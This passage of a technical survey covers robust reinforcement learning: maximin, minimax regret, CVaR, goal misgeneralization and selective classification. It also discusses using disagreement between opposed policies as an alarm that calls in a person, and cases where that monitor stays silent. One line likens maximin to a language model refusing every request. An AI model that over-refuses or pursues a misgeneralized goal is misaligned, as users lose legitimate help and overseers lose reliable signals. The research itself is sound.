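A threat-seeking policy may also be able to make the task impossible, a problem Pinto and colleagues avoided by capping their opponent's force. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) let one policy design mazes for another to solve. The surest way to lower the solver's score is to wall off the goal, but then every action earns 0 and the solver learns nothing. They saw the same effect with a simulated hopping robot whose opponent could twist its joints. Once the opponent's strength had risen from a tenth of the robot's to equal it, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

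Part of the problem is the worst-case rule itself. If even one maze is unsolvable, every policy has a worst case of 0, so a policy that never moves ranks as highly as one that solves every other maze.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to using the worst case as a reference point because it represents what a capable and malicious agent would do, whereas the usual worry about advanced AI is that it pursues a badly chosen goal and does harm as a by-product. They propose two alternatives, baseline value and orthogonal value. Baseline value is how good the outcome is if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is how good a very simple course of events would be if it had nothing to do with human preferences. This is roughly the value that remains when the benefits of human activity are gone.

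Suppose the baseline is 100, the orthogonal value is 0 and the worst case is −1,000. An agent that lowers the value to 40 has undone 60% of the baseline's benefit over the orthogonal value, but the same loss is only about 5% of the distance from the baseline to the worst case. The first measure is better for judging accidental harm, though it doesn't help a developer whose policy faces real attackers.

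### Minimax regret

One way to deal with impossible tasks is to change what the threat-seeking policy earns. A policy's regret in a situation θ is the best score that any policy could get there minus the policy's own score:

Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ).

The minimax regret rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. This regret differs from the regret over many rounds in the section on cycles.

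Suppose a delivery robot has to decide whether to set out without knowing if the road is open. A delivery is worth 10, a wasted trip is worth 0, and staying at the depot is worth 1 because it saves power.

| | Road open | Road blocked | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set out | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The maximin rule keeps the robot at the depot, much as a language model can play safe by refusing every request. Under minimax regret the robot sets out, because no choice could earn it much if the road is blocked. If it randomizes, setting out nine times out of ten, its largest regret falls slightly further, to 0.9.

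Avoidable harm still counts heavily under minimax regret. If setting out on a blocked road wrecked the robot, a loss of 100, the regret would be 101 and both rules would favour staying. For the same reason, minimax regret is still open to Harsanyi's objection. Choosing Chicago has an enormous regret if the plane crashes, and the weight given to that regret doesn't depend on how unlikely a crash is.

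*The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists both rules among the standard criteria for decisions without probabilities, along with Laplace's principle of treating all possibilities as equally likely. Dennis and colleagues match each of these to a training method. Laplace's principle corresponds to domain randomization, which trains a policy on randomly generated situations.

### Estimating regret with a second agent

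The best possible score is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates it by training a third policy called the antagonist. The threat-seeking policy designs a maze, and the cautious policy and the antagonist each try it several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the cautious policy's average. The threat-seeking policy and the antagonist both receive this difference as their reward, and the cautious policy receives its negative.

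The antagonist and the cautious policy both score 0 on an unsolvable maze, so the designer gains nothing from it. If faster solutions earn more, the designer does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the cautious policy can't. As the cautious policy improves, the designer has to find harder mazes.

Dennis and colleagues proved that the cautious policy has minimax regret at an equilibrium where the designer and the antagonist are jointly a best response to it. The two then count as one player in a zero-sum game, so the minimax theorem applies. If they are best responses only separately, the proof guarantees only that the cautious policy does at least as well as the antagonist in every maze, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

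In tests on Labyrinth, a maze designed by a person, PAIRED policies succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for policies trained against a worst-case designer and none for those trained on random mazes. On a harder maze, also designed by a person, PAIRED policies succeeded in 18% of attempts and the others in none. Each percentage comes from five policies making ten attempts each.

### Where regret training stalls

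Regret can stay high even when a policy has nothing left to learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze where the policy can't see which arm holds the goal. The correct arm earns 1 and the wrong one −1, so guessing earns 0 on average and leaves a regret of 1. An ordinary maze is worth at most 0.9, so its regret is always below 1. The designer therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, and the cautious policy may never learn to solve ordinary ones, even though it satisfies the minimax regret rule.

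Another experiment used a game with 64 levers, only one of which was correct. The stakes were ten times higher when the answer was hidden, so guessing left a regret of about 19.7, while regret with a visible answer couldn't exceed 2. A policy trained on levels (versions of the task) with high regret hardly ever saw the answer, and still chose almost at random when the answer was visible.

ReMiDi, the remedy from Beukman and colleagues, trains the policy on the highest-regret levels until learning settles, fixes its behaviour there, and then starts a new regret game on the levels the policy can tell apart from those. A policy trained this way always pulled the right lever when it could see the answer. They designed these tests to produce the problem, and they note that it has rarely mattered in earlier benchmarks.

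Poor estimates of regret are a more common problem. Many later methods drop the antagonist and replay stored levels that seem to have high regret, for example because the policy's best past score there is well above its critic's prediction. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that two standard estimates tracked the policy's success rate instead of its regret, so training kept returning to levels the policy had already mastered. The paper suggested choosing levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, which is highest when the policy succeeds half the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses this score to choose levels.

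Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that the standard estimates still miss the hardest levels, such as rare mazes where the policy has to fetch a key first. Their own estimate takes the highest total the critic predicted along the route and subtracts what the policy went on to earn. An overoptimistic critic can make an unsolvable level look promising, so they assign zero to any level the policy has never solved.

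Both scores therefore miss a solvable level that the policy has always failed, even though regret on that level is as high as possible. Learnability also has the T-maze problem, because a guess succeeds half the time, which gives the T-maze the highest possible score of 0.25. These scores can be good for choosing training levels, but they don't carry the minimax regret guarantee.

### Can regret keep a policy on the intended goal?

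A policy can be skilful and still pursue the wrong goal. For example, a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner may learn to run to that corner, and keep doing so when the cheese is elsewhere. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies whether regret training prevents it.

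If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes and scores run from 0 to 1, a policy that always runs to the corner lowers the average score by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average score can therefore produce this policy, which fails badly if most mazes in use have the cheese elsewhere. But the policy's largest regret is close to 1, so a threat-seeking policy that maximizes regret would keep placing the cheese away from the corner.

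Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum has an average regret of at most ε, however the mix of levels changes after training. The proof assumes that the policy can see the whole level. One policy could then be optimal on every level, so the minimum is 0, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on every level. The assumption fails in T-mazes, where the bound has to allow for the regret that no policy can avoid.

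The theorem covers only levels that the threat-seeking side can choose. It also requires the reward function to be correct on the rare levels that separate the two goals. If that function mistakenly rewarded reaching the corner, regret training would reinforce the mistake.

The experiments used three grid worlds. These were the corner task, a task where the cheese usually sits on a dish, and one where the mouse collects keys to open chests but may learn to hoard keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of revealing levels, where the intended and unintended goals require different behaviour, from 0.001% to 10%. Domain randomization needed about 10% to succeed in the corner and key tasks, and 1% in the dish task. All the regret methods succeeded with 1% in the corner task.

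The strongest method stored high-regret levels, made edited copies of them and calculated the best possible score exactly. It worked in all three tasks even when only one training level in 100,000 was revealing. In the dish task, when revealing levels were very rare, domain randomization still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret methods did after 200 million.

Developers rarely know the exact best score for a level, and without it, the same method did worse than domain randomization in the key task. In its place, the method used the highest score the policy had reached so far on each level. High scores seldom happen by chance on levels with few chests, so the method underestimated the regret on those levels and neglected them, though they were the ones that mattered. Regret training also failed when there were no revealing levels, unless the edits could create them. Some policies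 that did well overall still failed at particular cheese positions.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran the regret methods with a worst-case objective. With that objective, about 80% of the stored mazes in the corner task were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The resulting policies failed even when the cheese was in its usual place.

### Averaging over the worst few per cent

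Maximin and minimax regret ignore probabilities even when a developer has good ones. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α uses them to average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Suppose a robot earns 10 with probability 90%, 0 with probability 9% and −100 with probability 1%. Its average is 8, its worst case is −100, and its CVaR at α = 0.1 is −10.

CVaR does answer Harsanyi's objection. Suppose the good job in Chicago is worth 10, the poor job in New York 1 and death −10,000, and that one flight in a million crashes. The worst 5% of outcomes from choosing Chicago then average 9.8, compared with 1 for staying in New York. CVaR measures the spread of outcomes, so unlike a penalty on the variance between critics, it doesn't vanish as the critics gather data.

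Godbout and colleagues turn CVaR into a game against an adversary with a limited budget. After each action, the adversary can multiply the probabilities of the possible next states, as long as they still add up to 1. The product of its multipliers along the path taken can't exceed the budget η. For example, an adversary that starts with a budget of 10 and doubles a state's probability has 5 left if that state occurs.

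In the robot example, a budget of 10 lets the adversary raise the probability of −100 from 1% to 10% and the probability of 0 from 9% to 90%. The average becomes −10, which is the CVaR at 10%. In general, the cautious policy at equilibrium has the best CVaR at level α = 1/η. With a budget of 1, the adversary can't change anything, and the game reduces to ordinary training. A larger budget moves the objective towards the worst case, but the adversary can never produce a state whose original probability was zero.

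A pair of policies within ε of equilibrium also gives a CVaR within ε of the best. The result requires networks flexible enough to represent the optimal players and a simulator whose probabilities the developer can read and change. Godbout and colleagues consider only policies without memory, although the best policy for CVaR may need it. In their experiments, the method only matched an existing CVaR method.

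CVaR is less suitable against a real attacker, who can change the probabilities after training. It also doesn't solve the problem of impossible tasks. If 18% of mazes are unsolvable, every policy scores zero on its worst tenth of mazes. When Rutherford and colleagues use CVaR to test policies, they avoid this by sampling 10,000 random levels that are all solvable. They find the levels where a policy does worst and rerun it on them, so that bad luck in the first test doesn't count against it.

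### Opponents that fit the evidence

A developer can also train for the worst case among only those opponents that are consistent with the evidence. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games*, consider a player who has a simulator and records of an opponent's past games, but can't practise against the opponent. Equilibrium play would be safe but wouldn't exploit any weakness the records reveal. Training against a network that imitates the opponent is risky, because the imitation may be wrong in situations the records don't cover. In simulated football, a policy trained this way soon overfitted to the imitation and did much worse against the real opponent.

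They instead look for the policy that does best against the worst opponent consistent with the records. Suppose the mailbox agent's records show that the attacker never attacks by day, and contain nothing about the night. The agent should then open every file at once by day, which earns 2, and play the equilibrium strategy at night, which guarantees 2/7. Plain worst-case play would guarantee only 2/7 at any hour.

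Constrained self-play approximates this by training an opponent to defeat the cautious policy while penalizing it for departing from the recorded actions. At convergence, the cautious policy's guaranteed return falls short of the best possible by at most

R · √(2δ) · (1 + 2γδ/(1 − γ)²),

where R is the largest possible return, γ is the discount factor and δ is the largest KL divergence between the real and trained opponents in the recorded situations. With γ = 0.99, the shortfall is at most about 4% of R if δ is 0.0001. If δ is 0.01, the bound is 28 times R, which guarantees nothing. In practice, the method did better than training against a fixed imitation in a maze, a pursuit game, a contest between simulated robots and football.

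The guarantee holds only while the opponent keeps behaving as it did in the recorded data. An attacker who knows how the agent learns could send clean files by day until the agent stops inspecting them, and then attack. A floor's friction doesn't change in response to the robot's training, so a developer can more safely use past measurements to rule out environments than to rule out attackers.

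## What can it mean when the two policies disagree?

After training, a developer has two policies with opposite aims and could use the second as an alarm. The agent would run both in every new situation, act on its own while they agree, and ask a person for help when they differ. This alarm is useful only if disagreement indicates that the policies lack knowledge, but they can disagree when both have complete information and agree when both have learned the same mistake.

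### Actions, values and spread

The simplest comparison is between the actions the two policies choose, but this only works if they choose from the same options. In the mailbox game they don't, because one proceeds or inspects while the other attacks or holds off. The driver and adversary that Pan and colleagues trained share one set of actions, so a developer could compare what each would do in the same state.

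A developer could instead compare the two sides' value estimates, after reversing the sign of one. Or they could compare estimates within one side, for example by taking the variance between the driver's ten critics, which all estimate the driver's reward. These comparisons measure different things, though people often call all of them "disagreement".

Some researchers compare policies for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. *I Don't Think So* (2021) collects short stretches of play around states where two trained agents would choose different actions, to help people see how the agents differ.

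### Opposed goals

Suppose a car is drifting towards a wall on its left. Steering right is worth 2 to the driver, going straight 0 and steering left −2.5. The driver steers right, and an adversary controlling the same wheel steers left. Both may have perfect estimates of what the car will do. They disagree because one maximises the driver's reward and the other minimises it, so no amount of data would make them agree.

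The two policies would also disagree on an empty road where steering right is worth 2.00 and steering left 1.99. Near-ties like this may be common. *CARL* (2025) examined 294 states that an AI search agent passed through while answering 70 questions. In over half of them, resampling the agent's action had almost no effect on the outcome. An alarm triggered by any disagreement between the policies could therefore go off in many states where the choice hardly matters.

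The size of the difference in value is more informative:

I(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a).

This quantity measures how much depends on the next action, and researchers who explain the behaviour of trained agents already use it to judge a state's importance. In the Pac-Man tests of *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it picked out states where Pac-Man was right next to food or fairly close to a ghost.

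Other measures of importance compare the best action with the average instead of the worst, as *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) describes, or with the second best. If three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and −50, the best action beats the worst by 60, the average by about 20 and the second best by only 0.1. Comparing a maximiser with a minimiser gives 60, which is the right figure for somebody worried about a single terrible action.

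High stakes are a good reason to have a person watching, but they are different from both uncertainty and danger. If a car is certain to hit a wall whatever anyone does, every action has the same value, so the gap is zero even though the danger is high.

The gap also depends on learned values, which may be wrong. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) showed people the states that policies for the video game Pong treated as critical, meaning states where acting randomly would do much worse than acting optimally. One policy's set omitted a state that should have been critical, suggesting that the policy would probably miss balls coming from above. A small gap may therefore mean either that the choice of action matters little or that the policy hasn't learned how much it matters.

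A policy's randomness is a poor substitute for the gap. One common heuristic treats a state as critical if the policy strongly prefers a few actions, but *CARL* found that the policy was more random in the states it classed as critical. The findings probably conflict because the two define "critical" differently. *CARL* measures how much the outcome varies when the agent chooses again, so an agent that always makes the same choice shows no variation, however bad the alternatives are.

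### Random choices and equally good strategies

In the inspection game, the optimal cautious strategy proceeds with probability 1/7 and inspects otherwise. Suppose a developer runs two copies of it on the same file. One proceeds while the other inspects with probability

2 × (1/7) × (6/7) = 12/49,

or about 24%. Every payoff is known and both copies are exactly optimal, so there is nothing left to learn. The developer can avoid this false alarm by comparing the copies' probabilities instead of the actions they happen to draw.

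That doesn't help when a game has several equilibria. Suppose the company owns two identical scanners, A and B, and inspecting with either gives the same payoffs. One training run might produce a policy that proceeds with probability 1/7 and otherwise uses A, and another run might produce a policy that proceeds with the same probability but otherwise uses B. Their actions match only when both proceed, so they differ with probability 48/49. This difference doesn't affect the guaranteed payoff, because in a zero-sum game every optimal strategy guarantees the value of the game. Comparing the values of the actions would show this, since scanning with A is worth the same as scanning with B.

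### Unfinished training

Value estimates can reveal mistakes in training. Fix one pair of policies, and suppose that the driver's reward at each step is r and the adversary's is −r. From any given state and choice of actions, whatever the driver can expect to earn, the adversary can expect to lose. If both critics are exact for this pair, then

Q_P + Q_A = 0.

If the driver's critic estimates 3 and the adversary's estimates −2, at least one of them is wrong, and their errors add up to 1. Estimates that sum to zero can also be wrong, as 3 and −3 are when the driver's true value is 1.

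This check requires both critics to evaluate the same pair of policies from the same point in the game. The critics that Pan and colleagues trained don't do that. Their method updates each critic on the assumption that its own side will take its highest-valued action at its next turn, while the opponent's moves come from recorded play. Roughly, the driver's critic estimates how well the driver could do against the adversary, and the adversary's critic estimates how much damage the adversary could do to the driver. These estimates can add up to more than zero even if both are exact.

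Suppose that in the inspection game the agent always proceeds and the attacker never attacks. The agent can earn at most 2 against this attacker, and the attacker can earn at most 4 against this agent. The sum, 6, is the pair's exploitability, defined as the total of the two players' possible gains. If the critics compute these values exactly, a positive sum shows that at least one player can still improve, even if both know the whole payoff table. In Pan and colleagues' method, estimation errors would add to the sum. Their critics also learn from older play and start from different points in the turn order.

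Extra reward terms also break the check. In RACER, the adversary also loses R(s) when the robot is close to failure, so even exact critics for one pair of policies would not sum to zero. If R(s) were 0.5 at every step and the discount factor were 0.99, this term alone would make the sum −50. The bonuses each side earns for acting randomly would also change the sum.

A policy can also disagree with its own recent versions during training. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied methods that pick the action with the highest estimated value. In a typical set-up on Atari video games, a handful of updates changed the preferred action in a large fraction of states. They think the most likely cause is the noisy updates of deep learning, and they suggest that the changes may help exploration. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*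 (2024) describes how training on one batch of data shifts a network's outputs for states outside the batch, and how shifts in the values and in the policy then cause further shifts in each other.

Anyone comparing two policies should first compare each with its own version from a few updates earlier. If a policy's preferred action changes in 10% of states over those updates, a 10% difference from another policy is no evidence of anything beyond ordinary change during training.

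Developers can also reduce disagreement without resolving the uncertainty behind it. Wu and colleagues tracked the gap between one side's two critics during training. With RACER's consistency penalty, the gap was smaller and steadier than with the earlier method QARL, and the robustness scores were higher. The penalty may well make learning more stable. But it pulls the critics together without adding any observations, so a smaller gap doesn't mean the critics have learned more about the environment.

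### Missing knowledge

Disagreement between the policies is supposed to signal missing knowledge. Suppose a car has only ever trained on dry roads, and several critics fit that experience equally well. On ice, one critic might value braking hard at 2 and another at −2, because the data doesn't show which is right. Practice on ice would resolve the disagreement, but more training on the dry-road data might not.

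Comparing critics on the same side rules out opposed goals. Comparing their values instead of sampled actions rules out random choices and equally good strategies. The remaining spread comes from missing knowledge and unfinished training, which are harder to separate. A developer can train longer on the same data to see whether the spread shrinks, but optimisation problems could keep it large, and critics that started out alike could converge on the same estimate for ice without enough data to support it.

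### When a shared simulator is wrong

The opposite failure is more dangerous because no alarm goes off. Suppose the mailbox simulator has a bug and records the payoff for opening a malicious file as +3 instead of −4. Both policies train on this table:

| Payoff in the faulty simulator | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 3 | 2 |
| Inspect | 1 | 0 |

Proceeding is now better than inspecting, whatever the attacker does. The cautious policy learns to always proceed, which guarantees it a value of 2. The threat-seeking policy learns never to attack, because an attack would raise the agent's payoff from 2 to 3. Neither policy can gain by switching, so the pair is at equilibrium.

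In the real game, the agent loses 4 whenever an attacker sends a malicious file, but none of the comparisons reveal this. Both training runs lead to the same prediction, that the agent will proceed and earn 2. The two sides' values, 2 and −2, add up to zero. An ensemble of critics trained in the simulator would converge on these values, and its spread would disappear.

More adversarial training in the same simulator can't expose the bug, because the threat-seeking policy is trained to find whatever the simulator scores as harmful. The average reward in deployment might not expose it quickly either. If one file in a hundred is malicious, an agent that always proceeds averages a reward of 1.94 per file, barely less than the 2 it got in training.

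### Why the attack probability isn't a forecast

A classic result in statistics appears to support the view that the threat-seeking policy at least supplies a pessimistic forecast to compare with a more ordinary one. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) treats statistics as a zero-sum game in which an experimenter chooses a rule for turning data into decisions and Nature chooses the true state of the world. A prior is a probability distribution over the states Nature might choose. For each prior, some rule gives the best average result, and a least favourable prior makes this best result as bad as possible.

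Wald proved that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax strategy is also the best strategy on average under a least favourable prior. A minimax strategy earns at least the value of the game in every state, so it also averages at least that under any prior. Under a least favourable prior, no strategy can average more than the value, so the minimax strategy does as well as any strategy can. A least favourable prior always exists if there are finitely many states, as *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) notes, but with infinitely many there may be none.

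In the inspection game, the least favourable prior is the attacker's equilibrium strategy, which is to attack with probability 2/7 (about 29%). The cautious policy is optimal for someone who thinks that this fraction of files is malicious.

But 2/7 comes entirely from the four payoffs, with no information about how often anyone attacks. If the loss from opening a malicious file is 10 instead of 4, the least favourable prior falls to 2/13, or about 15%, because a lower probability that the file is malicious is now enough to make the agent indifferent between proceeding and inspecting. More damaging attacks would be a strange reason to predict fewer of them.

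Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, point out that there can be more than one least favourable prior. The delivery robot from the previous section is an example. It earns 10 for a delivery and 1 for staying at the depot. Under the maximin rule, any probability of a blocked road from 90% to 100% is least favourable, because each limits the robot's best average earnings to 1. Nobody could forecast all of these probabilities at once. For the same road, only 90% is least favourable under minimax regret.

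The prior also doesn't determine what the agent should do. When exactly 2/7 of files are malicious, the agent's options have equal expected value, so always proceeding does as well on average as the equilibrium strategy, even though always proceeding has a far worse guaranteed value.

A forecast should also respond to evidence. If each file had a 2/7 chance of being malicious, 20 clean files in a row would occur only about once in 840 times, so a forecaster who saw such a run would lower the estimate. The equilibrium strategy stays the same, since an attacker could start with the next file. Lim and Park suggest that anyone using a minimax rule should ask, after seeing the data, whether it is reasonable to act as if the updated least favourable prior described the remaining uncertainty. For the mailbox agent, the answer depends on whether someone is actually choosing when to attack.

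Wald remarked that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the experimenter's risk, but he thought it was perhaps reasonable to act as if Nature did, because the experimenter doesn't know Nature's choice. This advice about deciding under ignorance doesn't make 2/7 an estimate of anything, and the distance between 2/7 and somebody's real estimate doesn't measure how uncertain that estimate is.

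### Comparing models instead of players

A comparison can reflect uncertainty if it keeps the two policies fixed and varies the model of the world. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) does this for an agent that doesn't know how its actions and an adversary's will affect the next state. The paper's running example is a car learning to brake on changing road surfaces.

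From the data so far, the agent learns a predicted next state μ and a margin of uncertainty σ for each combination of state and actions. A model is plausible if its predictions stay within β · σ of μ everywhere, where β sets how much doubt to allow. With a single number for the state, every plausible model has the form

next state = μ + β · η · σ (plus random noise),

where η can take any value between −1 and 1 and may depend on the state and the actions. For a fixed pair of policies, Curi and colleagues choose η once to make the agent's expected return as high as possible and once to make it as low as possible. If the true dynamics are plausible, the true return lies between these two estimates. As data accumulate, σ shrinks and so does the gap. The random noise has its own term, so chance in the world doesn't count as missing knowledge.

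The mailbox example shows how comparing models differs from comparing players. Suppose the payoff for opening a malicious file is an unknown x, and both sides play the equilibrium strategies from the original table. The agent's expected payoff is then (22 + 2x)/49. If the company knows only that x lies between −10 and 3, the expected payoff is 0.57 under the best model and 0.04 under the worst, a gap of 0.53. If tests narrow x to between −5 and −3, the payoffs become 0.33 and 0.24, and the gap falls to 0.08. The tests don't change how opposed the players' goals are, or the 12/49 probability that two draws from the cautious strategy differ.

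The gap measures only the uncertainty that matters for the chosen policies. The gap is zero for any x if the agent always inspects, and it is the full width of the range if the agent always proceeds against constant attacks.

The disagreement also depends on the outcome one cares about. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) extends the method to tasks with a safety requirement, such as merging into a busy lane while other drivers react. The extended method computes separate best and worst estimates for reward and for safety, because the adversary that most reduces the agent's reward may not be the one that most threatens safety. For example, the driver who delays the merge longest may not be the one most likely to cause a crash. The gap between the best and worst estimates can therefore be small for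 expected reward but large for safety.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) builds a set of models in another way. Its agent gives every candidate model of the world a probability, updates the probabilities as it observes the world, and keeps the likeliest models until they cover, say, 95% of the total. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them, much as if it faced an adversary that could choose only from these models. The cut-off can exclude a model that correctly predicts a catastrophe. If four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 7% and 3%, the first three already cover 97%, so the agent ignores the fourth even if it is that model.

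Any such method is limited by the quality of its set of models. Curi and colleagues assume that their model is calibrated, meaning that with high probability the true dynamics stay within the stated margin everywhere. For neural networks, they suggest recalibrating the one-step-ahead predictions. That could correct margins that are too narrow for the data, but it wouldn't correct errors in the data from the faulty mailbox simulator. Models fitted to the simulator's records would all put x close to 3, and recalibrating them on more records from the same simulator wouldn't change that estimate.

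## When does disagreement provably signal uncertainty?

Suppose a scanner gives every attachment a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the malicious files are exactly those that score above some unknown threshold. In the company's records, the highest score of any clean file is 0.3 and the lowest score of any malicious file is 0.7, so every threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 fits. All of these thresholds classify a file with a score of 0.2 as clean and a file with a score of 0.9 as malicious. Those classifications must be right, because one of the thresholds is the true one. The thresholds disagree only on scores between 0.3 and 0.7, where the records don't determine the answer.

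Here disagreement can only come from missing knowledge. The candidates have the same goal, involve no randomness and fit all the data, which rules out the other sources from the previous section. But this holds only if the true rule is a threshold. If the security team sends out harmless test files that score above 0.95, every candidate will wrongly call them malicious.

### Answering only where every candidate agrees

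A selective classifier may decline to answer. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies the strategy from the example, which keeps every rule in a given class that fits the training data, answers where they all agree, and declines everywhere else. If the true rule is in the class, this strategy never gives a wrong answer, even if an attacker picks the input.

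They also prove that no other strategy with this certainty can answer more often. Suppose another strategy labels a file as clean when its score is 0.5. Some candidate rule that fits the records labels the file as malicious, and that rule could be the true one, so the strategy might be wrong.

A classifier that always declines is never wrong either, so the share of inputs it answers, its coverage, also matters. For a class of N rules and m random training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that with probability at least 1 − δ the coverage is at least

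1 − (N · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 100 rules and δ = 0.05, this is 92.8% after 1,000 examples and 99.3% after 10,000. Unlike the guarantee of no errors, this one requires new inputs to come from the same source as the training data. An attacker who sends only files with scores between 0.3 and 0.7 can't cause a mistake, but a person will have to check every file.

With an infinite class of classifiers, coverage can stay at zero however much data there is. El-Yaniv and Wiener show this with points on two facing arcs and the straight lines that could separate the arcs. After any number of examples, some line fits them all but separates the next point from the others on its arc. Coverage grows with the data in less contrived cases, such as points in a few bell-shaped clusters. Large neural networks raise a similar problem because they are so flexible that, for any answer to a new input, some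 network will usually fit all the training data and give that answer.

*Agnostic Selective Classification*, by Wiener and El-Yaniv, covers the case where no rule in the class is perfect. It gives a strategy that matches the best rule in the class on the inputs it answers, and the region where it declines to answer shrinks as data accumulate. But the best rule can itself be wrong, so agreement no longer proves that an answer is right.

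### Inputs that arrive one at a time

An agent's own actions affect what it sees next, so its inputs don't come from a fixed source. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) therefore lets an adversary choose each input. The algorithm must either answer accurately or output "I don't know", in which case it learns the correct answer. The aim is to limit the number of times it says "I don't know".

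With a finite list of rules and no noise, the algorithm can answer when all the remaining rules agree. When they disagree, it outputs "I don't know" and deletes the rules that turn out to be wrong. Each "I don't know" removes at least one rule, so this happens at most N − 1 times with a list of N rules.

Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. A fight breaks out if the first is present without the second. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs, so the algorithm outputs "I don't know" at most 89 times, although 1,024 different groups could turn up.

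The threshold example has no such limit, because an adversary can always pick another score inside the remaining range and leave some thresholds on either side of it. A finite list of rules can also require many "I don't know"s. If each rule requires some subset of n yes-or-no conditions to hold, an algorithm that may guess can learn the correct rule with at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that may never be wrong can need on the order of 2^(n/2) "I don't know"s. For n = 40, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million "I don't know"s.

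The framework can also distinguish missing knowledge from chance. To learn a biased coin's probability of heads to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, the algorithm needs (1/(2ε²)) · ln(2/δ) tosses, or 738 if ε and δ are both 0.05. After that it stops outputting "I don't know", even though each toss is still random.

If the true rule isn't on the list, the algorithm's answers can be wrong. It may never get the feedback to correct them, because it receives the correct answer only after outputting "I don't know", and it doesn't output that when all the rules make the same mistake.

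### Rejectron: searching for a rival

Nobody can list all the neural networks that fit a dataset. An alternative is to search for one that fits the data and still disagrees with the classifier in use. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, do this with an algorithm called Rejectron, for questions with two possible answers:

1. Train a classifier h on n labelled examples.
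2. Collect n new inputs without labels. An attacker who knows h may have chosen them.
3. Look for a rival in the same class that differs from h on as many of the new inputs as possible. Each difference on a training example costs more than the rival could gain on all the new inputs together.
4. If the rival differs from h on more than a share ε of the new inputs, decline to answer wherever the two differ, and return to step 3 with the inputs that are left. Otherwise stop, and use h on the rest.

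An ordinary learning algorithm can carry out step 3. The developer gives it the training examples, each repeated n + 1 times and labeled with h's answer, and the remaining new inputs, each labeled with the opposite of h's answer. Every round removes more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

Suppose the true rule is in the class and h fits the training data. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the new inputs it still answers, the true rule would be a successful rival, and Rejectron would not have stopped. Rejectron also never declines a training example, so it rarely declines fresh inputs from the same source.

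With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new inputs that h answers wrongly and the share of ordinary inputs that Rejectron would decline are both at most

√((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds d is 1, so the limit is 5.4% with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05. If d is a million, which is modest for a neural network, lowering the limit to 10% would take almost 7 billion labelled examples and as many new inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can do much better.

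Rejectron needs to see the new inputs as a group because an attacker could find one input that h gets wrong and send it a thousand times. A rule that decides in advance when to decline would accept every copy if it accepted the first. Rejectron detects that a rival classifier could change all thousand answers without contradicting the training data. In experiments with handwritten letters, a simplified version that ignores the training labels was accurate. It declined most of the repeated errors in one test, and most of the capital letters in another where the training data had only lower-case ones.

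The theorem doesn't limit how many of an attacker's inputs Rejectron refuses. No such limit is possible, because the attacker may send only unfamiliar inputs. The theorem also depends heavily on the class containing the true rule. If the best rule in the class is wrong 1% of the time, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals much below 10%, the square root of 1%.

### From a rival's disagreement to an error bound

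Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a rival for a different purpose, to estimate how often a trained classifier h will be wrong on new, unlabelled data, such as tissue images from another hospital.

A classifier's error rate is the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the truth. It follows that

error on new data = error on old data + (disagreement with the truth on new data − disagreement with the truth on old data).

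Without labels for the new data, nobody can calculate the difference in brackets. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a rival to make the same difference as large as possible, with the rival's answers in place of the truth. They call this difference the disagreement discrepancy. If the rival's discrepancy is at least as large as the truth's, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error on new data ≤ measured error on old data + measured discrepancy + √((n_old + 4n_new) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_old · n_new)).

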